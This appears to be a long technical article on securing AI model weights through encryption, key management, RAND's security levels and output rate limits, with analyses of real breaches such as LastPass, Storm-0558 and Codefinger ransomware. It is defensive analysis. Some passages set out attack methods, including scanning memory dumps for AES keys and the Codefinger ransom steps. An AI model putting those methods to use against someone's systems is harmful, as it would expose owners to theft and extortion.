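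If the intruder has already copied shard 7, none of the three operations helps. The intruder can decrypt the copy on their own computer without contacting KMS, so the developer has no request to refuse. Re-encrypting would still be worthwhile for shards the intruder hasn't copied, if the keys to those shards may also have leaked.

| What the thief has | Rotate | Rewrap under a new master key | Re-encrypt under new data keys |
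|---|---|---|---|
| A data key | No help | No help | Helps once the old ciphertext is gone |
| The master key | Protects only future data keys | Helps once the old wrapped keys are gone | Helps if a new master key wraps the new data keys |
| A data key and the ciphertext it opens | No help | No help | No help |
| The master key, wrapped keys and ciphertext | No help for this copy | No help | No help |

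AWS acknowledges that contracts and regulations are often the reason for rotating a master key. A key that encrypts data directly can reach its safe usage limit under heavy use, but a wrapping key is used far less. A developer who saves a 30-shard checkpoint every hour wraps about 263,000 keys a year, far below the AES-GCM limit of 4.3 billion messages.

Barker and Barker suggest using a master key that derives other keys for about a year. They say that how long a key should stay in use depends more on how well it is protected than on the strength of the cipher, because an intruder is more likely to get at a key in two years than in one. For keys that encrypt stored data, they recommend limiting the amount of data each key encrypts instead of setting an end date, and they allow decryption for as long as anyone needs the data.

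The new key has to be independent of the old one. If an operator computed next year's master key from this year's with HKDF, a thief who had this year's key could compute every later key. Barker and Barker bar US federal applications from replacing keys this way.

### Deleting a model by destroying its key

Deleting 140 GB of weights from every backup and replica is slow and hard to confirm. If the weights exist only as ciphertext, the developer can destroy the key instead, which makes every copy unreadable at once, including copies the developer doesn't control.

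For example, suppose a thief has copied all 30 encrypted shards, with their wrapped keys, but has no permission to use KMS. The ciphertext is useless for now, but the thief may keep it and try to get the permission later. The developer can end this threat in three steps:

1. Create a new KMS key and use it for all further wrapping. AWS's *Rotate keys manually* calls this manual rotation.
2. Re-encrypt the model under new data keys, and rewrap any other data keys that depend on the old KMS key.
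3. Delete the old KMS key.

Once the old master key is deleted, a thief who copied the encrypted model and its wrapped data keys can't unwrap those keys. Automatic rotation doesn't achieve this, because AWS keeps the old key material until the customer deletes the whole KMS key. Rewrapping the same data keys under a new master key isn't enough either, because the servers would still be using those data keys, and if the thief later broke into a server, they could use them to decrypt the stolen copy.

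Deleting a KMS key makes everything that depends on it unreadable, so a developer who may want to delete models separately should give each its own KMS key. AWS first marks the key as pending deletion, and the owner can cancel the deletion during that period. Customers who import their own key material into KMS can also set an expiry date for it.

Unencrypted copies of the key are the weak point. A server may still have the data key in memory, or an engineer may have saved it in a file while debugging. Barker and Barker recommend keeping a record of everyone who receives a copy, so that the owner can have every copy destroyed. They note that deleting a key may leave traces on the storage medium, and that a key held in the same memory cells for a long time can become "burned in". An outsider, such as a customer whose records were in the training data, cannot check that every copy of a 32-byte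 key is gone.

Destroying keys conflicts with the need for backups. RAND advises developers to back up their weights regularly, but a backup of encrypted weights is useless without the key. Barker and Barker therefore consider it prudent to keep copies of master keys for as long as anyone needs the data, but they warn that each extra copy gives a thief another place to find the key.

### Splitting a master key among several people

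A developer can reduce this risk by dividing the backup of a master key, K, among several people. The simplest way is to generate 32 random bytes, A, and compute B = K ⊕ A. One person keeps A and another keeps B. Each part alone is random noise, and XORing the two gives K. If either person loses their part, K can't be recovered from the backup.

Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a more forgiving method in 1979. It can split a key among five people so that any three can recover it. The developer makes the key the constant term of a formula whose other coefficients are random:

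f(x) = K + a·x + b·x²

Person 1 receives f(1), person 2 receives f(2), and so on. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. For a small example, take the prime 97, the key K = 42, and the random coefficients a = 15 and b = 7:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 3 | 53 | 20 | 1 |

Three points determine the curve, and so its value at zero, which is the key. For persons 1, 2 and 3, the calculation is

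K = 3·f(1) − 3·f(2) + f(3) = 192 − 9 + 53 = 236

and 236 leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 97. Two people together learn nothing. For each of the 97 possible keys, exactly one curve of this form passes through their two points, so every key remains equally likely. A real 256-bit key needs a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶, but the method is the same. The developer can lose two shares without losing the key, and a thief has to obtain three.

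Splitting a key suits a backup in a safe much better than a key in daily use, since three people can't assemble every time a server starts. The machine that combines the shares holds the whole key in memory, so it should be an HSM. FIPS 140-3 allows this at level 3, where keys may enter or leave a module only encrypted, through a trusted channel, or in separate parts. A developer who wants a split backup of an AWS KMS key has to generate the key elsewhere, split it, and import it, because KMS doesn't export keys it generated.

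### Quantum computers and wrapped keys

A large quantum computer would weaken AES-256 only slightly in practice. The best known general attack, Grover's algorithm, would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which would still take about 10²² years at a billion steps per second. A million machines would speed up the search only a thousandfold.

Public-key encryption is much more exposed to quantum computers than symmetric encryption, because RSA and elliptic-curve methods depend on mathematical problems that a quantum computer could solve efficiently. NIST sorts algorithms that should resist quantum computers into categories from 1 to 5, with AES-256 as the benchmark for category 5. According to Barker and Barker, RSA and elliptic-curve methods don't reach category 1.

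The wrapped keys that AWS KMS returns are safe in this respect, because AWS doesn't allow a public-key KMS key to wrap data keys. Public-key methods can still enter in other places:

- **The network connection.** A plain data key travels from KMS to the server over an encrypted connection. If the two ends agreed on the connection's key with an elliptic-curve method, someone who recorded the traffic could decrypt it later.
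- **Release to verified hardware.** KMS can encrypt a data key so that only a server that has passed remote attestation can read it. The only algorithm that AWS accepts for this is a form of RSA.
- **Checkpoints that the writer can't read back.** A developer may give training machines only a public key, so that they can wrap new data keys but not unwrap old ones.

The replacement is ML-KEM, which NIST specifies in the standard FIPS 203. It is a key-encapsulation mechanism, which NIST's *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* defines as a way for two parties to establish a shared secret key over a public channel. For the training machines, it would work as follows:

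1. A well-guarded machine generates a pair of keys and gives the public one to the training machines.
2. For each shard, a training machine runs ML-KEM with the public key. This produces a random 32-byte secret and a ciphertext that contains it.
3. The training machine wraps the data key under the secret with AES-256-GCM, stores the ciphertext and the wrapped key beside the shard, and erases the secret and the data key.
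4. To read the shard, the guarded machine recovers the secret from the ciphertext with its private key, then unwraps the data key.

ML-KEM comes in three sizes. ML-KEM-512 is in security category 1, ML-KEM-768 in category 3 and ML-KEM-1024 in category 5, which matches the strength of AES-256. An ML-KEM-1024 ciphertext is 1,568 bytes long, so 30 shards with one ciphertext each need about 47 kB.

The switch to ML-KEM has to come before a theft. Barker and Barker advise assuming that anyone who had access to ciphertext may have kept it to decrypt later. If a thief copies the 140 GB of encrypted weights today, along with data keys wrapped under RSA, rewrapping the developer's own copies of the keys with ML-KEM next year won't protect the stolen ones. This matters more the longer the weights stay sensitive. A model that is ordinary by the time a quantum computer can break RSA will have little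 commercial value, but it may still contain traces of private training data.

NIST is still revising its guidance. Comments on the SP 800-57 draft closed on 5 February 2026, according to Barker and Barker. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, an undated guide from a security company, says that the draft isn't final and that Revision 5, from 2020, still applies. The draft no longer lists how long each algorithm remains approved, and refers readers to SP 800-131A instead. NIST has also published a draft revision of SP 800-131A, and says the final version is under internal review.

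## Which kinds of theft encryption stops

Encryption at rest protects the weights from a thief who gets the model file but neither the data key nor access to a running program that has already decrypted the file. This covers many thefts from storage, but not theft by people and programs that need the weights to do their jobs, or by anyone who takes over their accounts.

The table assumes that the application encrypts the weights and that a KMS holds the master key, as in the previous section.

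| Thief | What they obtain | What limits the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Finder of a discarded drive or backup | Ciphertext, unless the drive also holds a key or a decrypted copy | Usually nothing more is needed |
| Someone who copies a storage bucket | Ciphertext, wrapped keys and readable headers | Denying them use of the KMS key |
| Storage administrator without key rights | The same, and the power to delete or replace files | Signatures, and separate control of keys |
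| Researcher allowed to load the model | All the weights | Limits on what leaves the machine |
| Intruder in control of an inference server | All the weights and their data keys | Limits on what leaves the machine, and monitoring |
| Customer who imitates the model | A similar model, with few or none of the original weights | Limits on queries |

### Thieves who reach only the storage

Drives fail regularly in a data centre, and a failed drive may not respond to a wipe command even though a specialist could still read its data. According to RAND, storage devices thrown away without being wiped or shredded give attackers an easy, low-risk opportunity. If the drive contains only ciphertext, an attacker who recovers it cannot read the model files.

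Drives from inference servers need more care because they can contain decrypted weights or keys. When memory runs short, the operating system may move some of its contents to a swap file on disk, and when a program crashes, the system may save the program's memory to a file for debugging. Disk encryption underneath the application's own encryption protects both files. It doesn't protect backup tapes made before the developer started encrypting, so someone has to find and destroy those.

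A storage bucket is a container for files in a cloud service. One wrong setting, or a shared link that grants too much access, can open it to strangers. RAND cites a 2023 news report that AI researchers at Microsoft had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data. If the settings let a stranger in, the storage service's own encryption protects the files only if it depends on a key in the customer's KMS that the stranger has no permission to use. With application encryption, the stranger gets only ciphertext.

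A storage administrator can copy all the files in the bucket but cannot decrypt them without permission to use the key. In many companies, though, the same few people administer the whole cloud account, and an administrator who can change permissions can grant themselves access to the key. Encryption therefore stops theft by a storage administrator only if someone else controls the key permissions.

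An administrator can also steal the weights by changing the software that loads them. Suppose the bucket holds the loading program as well as the model. The administrator adds a few lines that upload the weights after decryption, and waits for a server to restart. The server has permission to use the key, so it decrypts the model and uploads the plaintext. To prevent this, servers should run only code signed with a developer key that the storage administrator can't use.

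### Thieves who reach a running program

A researcher authorized to load the model gets decrypted weights and can save them to an unencrypted file with one more line of Python. The KMS log records only an ordinary Decrypt request.

What an intruder can steal from an inference server depends on how much access they gain. A flaw in a web program might let an outsider download any file on the server's disk, but an encrypted model file would be useless to them. An intruder with full control of the machine can read the keys and the decrypted weights from memory, but they still have to transfer the 140 GB of weights elsewhere without anyone noticing.

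### Customers who imitate the model

A customer can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its file. In distillation, the customer sends the model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has different weights and may be worse, but the customer avoids much of the cost of developing the original. Encrypting the file doesn't prevent this, because the customer needs only the answers, which the model is meant to provide.

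Model extraction is an attempt to recover the weights themselves. RAND cites *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20. That layer is a small part of a model, and the attack did not recover the rest.

RAND recommends limiting how many requests each account can make and looking for suspicious patterns, both within one customer's sessions and across all customers, since an imitator may open many accounts. A patient imitator can still look much like a legitimate customer. At higher security levels, RAND also suggests adding a little random noise to the outputs. It considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than its other measures.

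### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the origin of the scale from SL1 to SL5. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and drew up a list of minimum measures for each level:

| Level | Whom it should stop | Encryption and keys | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis | Relevant groups of employees, with a log |
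| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | At least 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system | Relevant employees; weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Weights and keys on dedicated machines | No direct reading, even by authorized staff |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, which protects weights in use | Hardware limits on all output |
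| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | An isolated network or purpose-built hardware |

The longer key at SL2 matters less than the rules that come with it. Nobody can search through 2¹²⁸ keys, so a thief who faces 128-bit encryption will look for the key instead. SL2 makes keys harder to steal by keeping them out of ordinary files and requiring authentication before anyone uses them. It also requires the developer to prevent stray copies of the weights on its network or search for them regularly.

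SL2 does not cover theft by insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, criticizes Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He objects that SL2 stops neither insiders nor organized cybercriminals.

At SL3, the machines that store weights or keys can't share hardware with less secure programs. Nobody may read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy, such as one for a new data centre. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies.

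The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels summarise expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether a developer that follows the SL3 list would defeat an SL3 attacker.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, sets out 262 security controls for reaching that level, adapted from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND thinks a developer could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months. The number of controls gives some idea of how much a developer still has to do after encrypting the files.

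### Three ways to use weights without reading them

Researchers have to work with the weights somehow, so RAND proposes three kinds of access for SL3:

- The researcher calls a few functions that the security team has reviewed. One runs the model on an input and returns the result of its last layer. Another performs the backward calculation that training needs.
- The researcher runs any code they like on a machine that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave it.
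- The researcher works without restrictions in a room with no outside network, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

The functions are hard to review. One that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a researcher could call it 70 billion times and copy a model of that size. RAND also warns against letting people supply their own loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training, because an engineer could write one that reveals the weights. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work give full access to the weights, so they fit none of the three arrangements.

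### Forty years to copy a file

Limiting the output takes advantage of a difference in size. A researcher who wants to know whether an experiment worked may need only a few kilobytes of results, while a thief needs gigabytes. RAND's example is a server that accepts any amount of code and data but sends out at most 400 KB an hour. At that rate, the 140 GB model would take

140 GB ÷ 400 KB per hour = 350,000 hours ≈ 40 years

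RAND describes this as about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB an hour is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND may have meant bytes.

A thief doesn't need all 140 GB, though. A 4-bit copy of 35 GB would take about 10 years. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the model in memory. For the 140 GB model that is 14 GB, which would take four years. One reason for this advice is that many large models are divided into "experts", only some of which run for each token, so a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Another is that someone will probably find better ways to shrink a model.

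RAND also suggests giving approved researchers a quota of 1 GB a month to use as they wish, with a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. These figures are for models of a terabyte or more, and they protect a smaller one much less:

| Output allowed | 140 GB | 35 GB (4-bit copy) | 14 GB (tenfold margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 400 KB an hour | 40 years | 10 years | 4 years |
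| One account with 1 GB a month | 12 years | 3 years | 14 months |
| 50 accounts with 1 GB a month each | Under 3 months | Within one month's quota | Within one month's quota |

An intruder who controlled 35 of the 50 accounts could take the 4-bit copy in one day, unless the server also limited how fast each account could use its quota. One dishonest researcher would need about three years, leaving plenty of time for someone to notice.

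RAND's general rule is that the data leaving in a year should total less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. For 140 GB of weights, that is 1.4 GB a year, or about 160 KB an hour, so even the 400 KB example is too high. The tenfold margin lowers the limit to 16 KB an hour, roughly five pages of text, which researchers could hardly work with. RAND concedes that rate limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

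Fine-tuned models are harder to protect. Many developers leave a public model unchanged and train an adapter, a compact set of adjustments to it. An adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model might be 400 MB. A thief can download the public model and needs to steal only the adapter, which would take about six weeks at 400 KB an hour.

### Limits on servers that answer customers

A public service has to send out much more data than a research server does. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model produced about 43 tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 620 KB an hour, so one continuous conversation would exceed RAND's 400 KB.

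At SL4, RAND wants hardware to limit the combined output of all connections to the machines that hold the weights, for example to 5 per cent of the model's size per year. That would allow about 800 KB an hour for the 140 GB model, not enough for two such conversations, and 5.7 MB an hour for a one-terabyte model, enough for nine. Compressing the text would allow somewhat more conversations, but a busy service still couldn't run within these limits. RAND says the threshold needs more research.

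A looser limit would still slow a thief down. Suppose a server handles 100 of these conversations at once and can send out 62 MB an hour. An intruder who used the whole connection would need more than three weeks to steal the 35 GB copy, and customers would complain within the first minute. Hiding the weights in a tenth of the traffic would stretch the theft to about eight months.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, each side seems right about some systems. Strict limits are realistic for research on very large models, where the results are small and the weights are huge. For a popular service running a 140 GB model, the limits would have to be so loose that the developer would also need to monitor outgoing data.

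Anthropic announced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* in May 2025. It said it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights, and that access to the weights required authorization from two people.

Two-person approval stops a dishonest employee acting alone, but not two who cooperate or an intruder who has taken over both employees' computers. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that guards the weights, so that an intruder can't do both while everyone is asleep.

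### Two leaked models and a trade-secret case

In three well-known cases, the person who copied the material had permission to open it, or very probably did. These cases show the kind of theft that encryption at rest would have had to prevent. They don't prove that insiders cause most thefts, since a company may never discover that an outsider has copied its weights, or may not disclose it.

Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and they spread across the internet from there. The leak most likely came from an approved recipient or someone they had shared the files with. Meta could have encrypted the download, but it would have had to give every recipient the key, and a recipient could have posted the decrypted weights just as easily.

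In January 2024 a Mistral model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the example here, appeared on Hugging Face under an unfamiliar name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The customer was entitled to run the model, and the employee evidently had access to the files. Mensch said that the leaked version was watermarked, which can help identify who leaked a model but can't undo the leak. He said it was also quantized, meaning that it used fewer bits per weight. This smaller copy was still good enough to attract attention, which supports RAND's advice to base output limits on a 4-bit copy.

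The third case involved documents about Google's AI infrastructure. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Beginning in May 2022, he spent about a year uploading files to his personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Prosecutors said at trial that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

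Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The argument did not persuade the jury, but such wide access is a real security problem, because encryption does little to protect a document that the system decrypts for thousands of people.

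Logs are limited too, because they record which badge or account was used but can't establish on their own who used it. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office. Colleagues may provide the missing evidence. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that in almost 40 per cent of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

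In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years, according to the US Department of Justice. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, which was still above the guideline range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

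Output limits of the kind RAND proposes for weights would not have prevented this theft either. Infobae puts the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. At 3 KB of plain text per page, all 14,000 would take less than five days to send at 400 KB an hour, and the 105 pages would take less than an hour. In a separate report, RAND considers algorithmic insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across so many people and places.

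## How encryption keys are stolen, misused or lost

At 400 KB an hour, one of the output limits RAND suggests, copying the 140 GB model off a server would take 40 years, while copying a 32-byte key would take less than a third of a second. In hexadecimal the key is 64 characters long, short enough to fit in a chat message or a photograph of a screen, and nobody can set a limit on outgoing data low enough to stop the key from getting out.

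A thief needs both the key and the ciphertext it decrypts, but can get them in either order, from different places and years apart. The ciphertext is often easier to get, because there are copies in backups and on the disks of every inference server, and staff may take less care of files they know are encrypted.

If a KMS holds the master key, a thief can use a stolen password or access token that permits Decrypt requests in place of the key, until the developer cancels that password or token.

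### Source code, configuration and logs

A programmer testing a loading program may paste a key into the code, meaning to remove it later. Version control software such as Git keeps every earlier version of a file, so the key stays in the history after the programmer deletes the line, and every colleague who has copied the repository has it too. Keys in configuration files spread similarly when someone packages the files with a program and sends the package to a hundred servers. Keys in logs are easier to overlook. Many programs log all their settings when they start, or all the details of a failed request, and far more people may have access to a central log store than were meant to have the key.

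Credentials leak in the same way. According to Microsoft's *Month Archives* (2023), an employee contributing to open-source AI models put a link to a storage account in a public code repository. The link included an access token with far more permissions than necessary. This was the 38-terabyte exposure that RAND cites.

Developers can avoid this by putting only the name of the KMS key in the code and having the program request the data key when it runs. Scanning tools can also search code for secrets before anyone publishes it. They work best on credentials with a recognizable format, such as an AWS access key, and are less reliable with an AES key, which is just 32 random bytes. If a data key has already reached a shared repository, the developer should assume someone has copied it and should re-encrypt the files with a new key.

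### Process memory and crash dumps

A program that decrypts weights has the key in its memory, at least briefly. If it crashes while the key is there, the system may save the key in a crash dump, a file used for debugging. Engineers may send this file to colleagues or a software supplier.

An AES-256 key is easy to find in a memory dump. AES-256 expands its 32-byte key into 15 round keys of 16 bytes each, and programs usually keep all 240 bytes in memory while they work. The first 32 bytes are the original key, and the rest follow from them by a fixed rule. A thief can therefore treat the 32 bytes at each position in the dump as a possible key, compute the bytes that should come next, and check whether they match. At 100 million positions per second, searching a 140 GB dump would take 23 minutes.

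A dump of that size from an inference server probably also contains the decrypted weights, so the key would be the smaller loss. A dump from a small program that only fetches or derives keys is more dangerous, because it may be only a few megabytes and people would attach it to a support request without hesitation.

Developers can switch off crash dumps for programs that handle keys, or tell the operating system to leave out the part of memory that holds the keys. If a loading program erases its data keys as soon as it has decrypted the weights, later dumps won't contain them. Any dumps that engineers need should stay on the protected network, and the security team can first search them for keys as a thief would.

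### Accounts that can decrypt too much

Suppose an engineer sets up a job that converts model A to 8 bits. The job only needs permission to decrypt model A, but the engineer lets it use every KMS key in the company to avoid having to request access again for model B. The job also runs software from outside the company. An intruder who exploits a flaw in that software can decrypt every model the company owns.

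If each model has its own KMS key, an engineer can grant permission to use just one key, and only while a job is running. AWS also lets the owner of a KMS key restrict Decrypt requests by their labels, so that an account can unwrap only data keys marked "version: 3". Someone has to review these permissions regularly, because people hardly ever notice one that is no longer necessary.

Model hosts face this risk too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder in July 2026 reached several of the company's service credentials and harvested others for its cloud systems and computing clusters. According to the disclosure, the company replaced the affected credentials and began a wider replacement of secrets as a precaution.

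### Backups that contain the key

Even if a developer keeps the encrypted model and its key on separate disks, a nightly backup may copy both to the same place. Anyone who steals that backup can then decrypt the model. Wrapping the key prevents this unless the backup also includes a credential that can unwrap it, as a backup of a whole server often does.

The keys need a separate backup, in an account that the administrators of the ordinary backups can't open. A simple test is to ask a colleague to run the model from its backup alone. If the colleague can run it, a thief who stole that backup could too.

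### Administrators who control both the keys and the log

An administrator who can edit the key policy can give themselves permission to decrypt, unwrap the 30 data keys of the 140 GB model, and then undo the change. The log should record each step, but if the administrator can delete log entries, there may be no sign of what happened. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account can do the same.

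To prevent this, developers can send the log to a separate account, where the key administrators can't delete or change entries. A second person should approve changes to the key policy, and an alert about each change should go to someone outside the team.

The log also has to go back years, because a company may take that long to discover a theft. The entries need little storage. When a hundred servers load the model, they create 3,000 entries of about 2 KB each, which take up about 6 MB in total.

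### The LastPass breach of 2022

Two breaches, both described at length by the victims and government investigators, show how these failures combine. Neither involved model weights. The first was at LastPass, which stores its customers' passwords in encrypted "vaults".

LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud storage, encrypted under a storage key that the company managed. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, describes how LastPass had separated the things a thief would need:

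| What the thief needed | Where LastPass kept it |
|---|---|
| The storage key, itself encrypted | A source code repository |
| The key that decrypts the storage key | The work vaults of four senior employees |
| An AWS access key | The work vault of at least one of them |
| The encrypted backups | Amazon's cloud storage |

This was a reasonable design, since no single place held everything. It failed in about ten days:

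1. On 11 August 2022, an alert went off when a software developer's account attempted commands that it had no permission to use. An intruder had taken over the developer's laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, with the encrypted storage key among them.
2. On 12 August, an intruder broke into a senior engineer's home computer through an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films and music. They recorded the engineer's master password as it was typed. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, so one password opened both.
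3. LastPass began replacing the readable credentials in the stolen code. Between 16 and 18 August it also replaced its AWS access keys. It believed that the storage key was safe, because the key that decrypts it was somewhere else.
4. On 20 August, the intruder exported the contents of the engineer's work vault. Between 19 August and 22 September, they used the stolen keys to download the backups.

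The ICO speaks of one "threat actor" but says it has no proof that the same person or group was behind both break-ins.

Replacing the AWS access keys didn't keep the intruder out, apparently because the intruder could still read the vault that held the new ones. A developer who replaces a leaked credential has to be sure the intruder can't see the replacement. Replacing the storage key would have been more work, because LastPass would have had to re-encrypt the backups. But it would have made the stolen copy useless if LastPass had finished before the download began and kept the new key from the intruder.

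An alert about the second break-in on 15 October didn't reach LastPass's security team until 2 November. It had gone to a mailing list of GoTo employees and one LastPass engineer. LastPass was separating from GoTo, and for a while nobody knew whose job it was to investigate.

The storage key let the intruder read the email addresses of about 1.6 million people in the UK alone, and the phone numbers of about 248,000. LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba (2023), reported in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* that the intruder also took an encrypted backup of a database used for logging in. LastPass had stored the backup's decryption key separately, but the intruder had stolen that as well.

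The passwords in the vaults had a second layer of encryption, applied on each customer's device with a key derived from a master password that LastPass never receives. The intruder copied the vaults of 1.2 million UK customers with this layer intact, but could still guess master passwords offline. Each guess took 100,100 rounds of hashing at the default setting of the time. The ICO has seen no evidence that anyone read the vaults' contents, but a regulator could not detect offline guesses.

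A developer's servers must decrypt a model's weights to run it, so the company must have the key to any model in service. But most checkpoints from a training run never go into service. The developer can encrypt those with a separate key kept offline, where no server can use it. An intruder who took over every inference server would then get the current model but couldn't decrypt the archived checkpoints.

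### The Microsoft signing key

The second breach involved a signing key. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a signed token, and the mail servers accept any token with a valid signature. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to forge tokens. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, links the group to China. The group read the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government accounts too.

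The US State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft in June 2023, with the help of a detailed mail log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence.

Nobody has established how or when the key left Microsoft. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) described the route it considered most probable. According to the report, the signing system crashed in April 2021, and the key was wrongly included in the crash dump. Staff moved the dump to a debugging network connected to the internet, and scanning tools failed to find the key in it. Storm-0558 then got to the dump through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of this last step because it hadn't kept them long enough.

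In March 2024 Microsoft corrected the same page to say that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that a mistake had let the key leave the secure environment and that Storm-0558 had found it on a debugging system. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticized the delay, because Microsoft had admitted to it in November 2023 that the earlier explanation was inaccurate but took another four months to correct it. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer, and could not show which one was right. Storm-0558 did break into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, but no direct evidence connects that intrusion with the key.

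The crash dump is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed cause, and a good reason to keep keys out of dumps.

The report explains with much more certainty why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the procedure was linked to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still valid.

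If Microsoft had retired the signing key on time, its servers would have rejected Storm-0558's tokens. Retiring a data key, however, does not protect ciphertext that a thief has already copied. Misuse of a data key is also harder to detect. Storm-0558 had to send its tokens to Microsoft's servers, and once Microsoft had withdrawn the key, any new token signed with it was clearly forged. A thief can decrypt stolen weights on their own computer without sending the developer anything that would reveal the misuse.

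The panel recommends that cloud companies replace keys automatically and regularly, store them in isolated systems such as HSMs, limit the scope of each key, and keep enough logs to find the cause of an intrusion. For model weights, limiting scope is probably more useful than replacing keys often, because if each key opens only one version of one model, the developer knows what a thief can read even without knowing how the thief got the key.

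### When the owner can't decrypt the model

If the key is lost, even the developer can't decrypt the model. Keys can be lost without any intruder. An administrator might delete a KMS key that nobody has used for two years, unaware that it protects an archived model. A list of which files depend on which key prevents this, as does a regular test in which a program decrypts one block from each archived shard.

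How much the developer can recover depends on what has gone wrong:

| What has happened | Way back |
|---|---|
| Someone has scheduled the KMS key for deletion | Cancel the deletion during the waiting period |
| The KMS key is gone | A server that still has the weights in memory, or data keys also wrapped under another master key |
| The wrapped data keys are gone | Another copy of the wrapped keys |
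| Imported key material has expired | Import the same material again |
| The cloud provider has suspended the account | Copies of the files and keys with another provider |

A developer who discovers that a master key is gone should not restart the inference servers, because their memory may hold the last readable copy of the weights. An authorized engineer can save that copy under a new key. Developers can prepare for such a loss by wrapping each data key twice, under master keys in two separate accounts, although this gives a thief a second account to try. For 30 shards, the second set of wrapped keys takes up another 5 kB.

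### Ransom attacks on cloud storage

In January 2025 the security company Halcyon reported that criminals were using Amazon's own encryption to lock customers out of their files. Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) stresses that the attack exploits no flaw in AWS. The criminals, whom Halcyon calls Codefinger, had attacked at least two victims, according to ITPro's *Hackers are turning Amazon S3 bucket encryption against customers*. The attack goes like this:

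1. The attackers get hold of AWS credentials that can read and write the victim's files.
2. They generate an AES-256 key and keep it on their own computer.
3. They have Amazon's storage service encrypt the files under that key. The service lets customers supply their own keys, a feature that LastPass used for its backups.
4. They demand money for the key.

AWS can't recover the key because it stores only an HMAC of it, as Wiz's *Codefinger ransomware campaign targeting S3 buckets* explains. AWS can use the HMAC to check whether a key sent later is the right one, but nobody can derive the key from the HMAC.

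If the developer had already encrypted the model, this attack would add a second layer of encryption. The attackers don't need the developer's keys and never see the weights. They also don't need to move 140 GB out of Amazon's network, so limits on outgoing data would not stop them.

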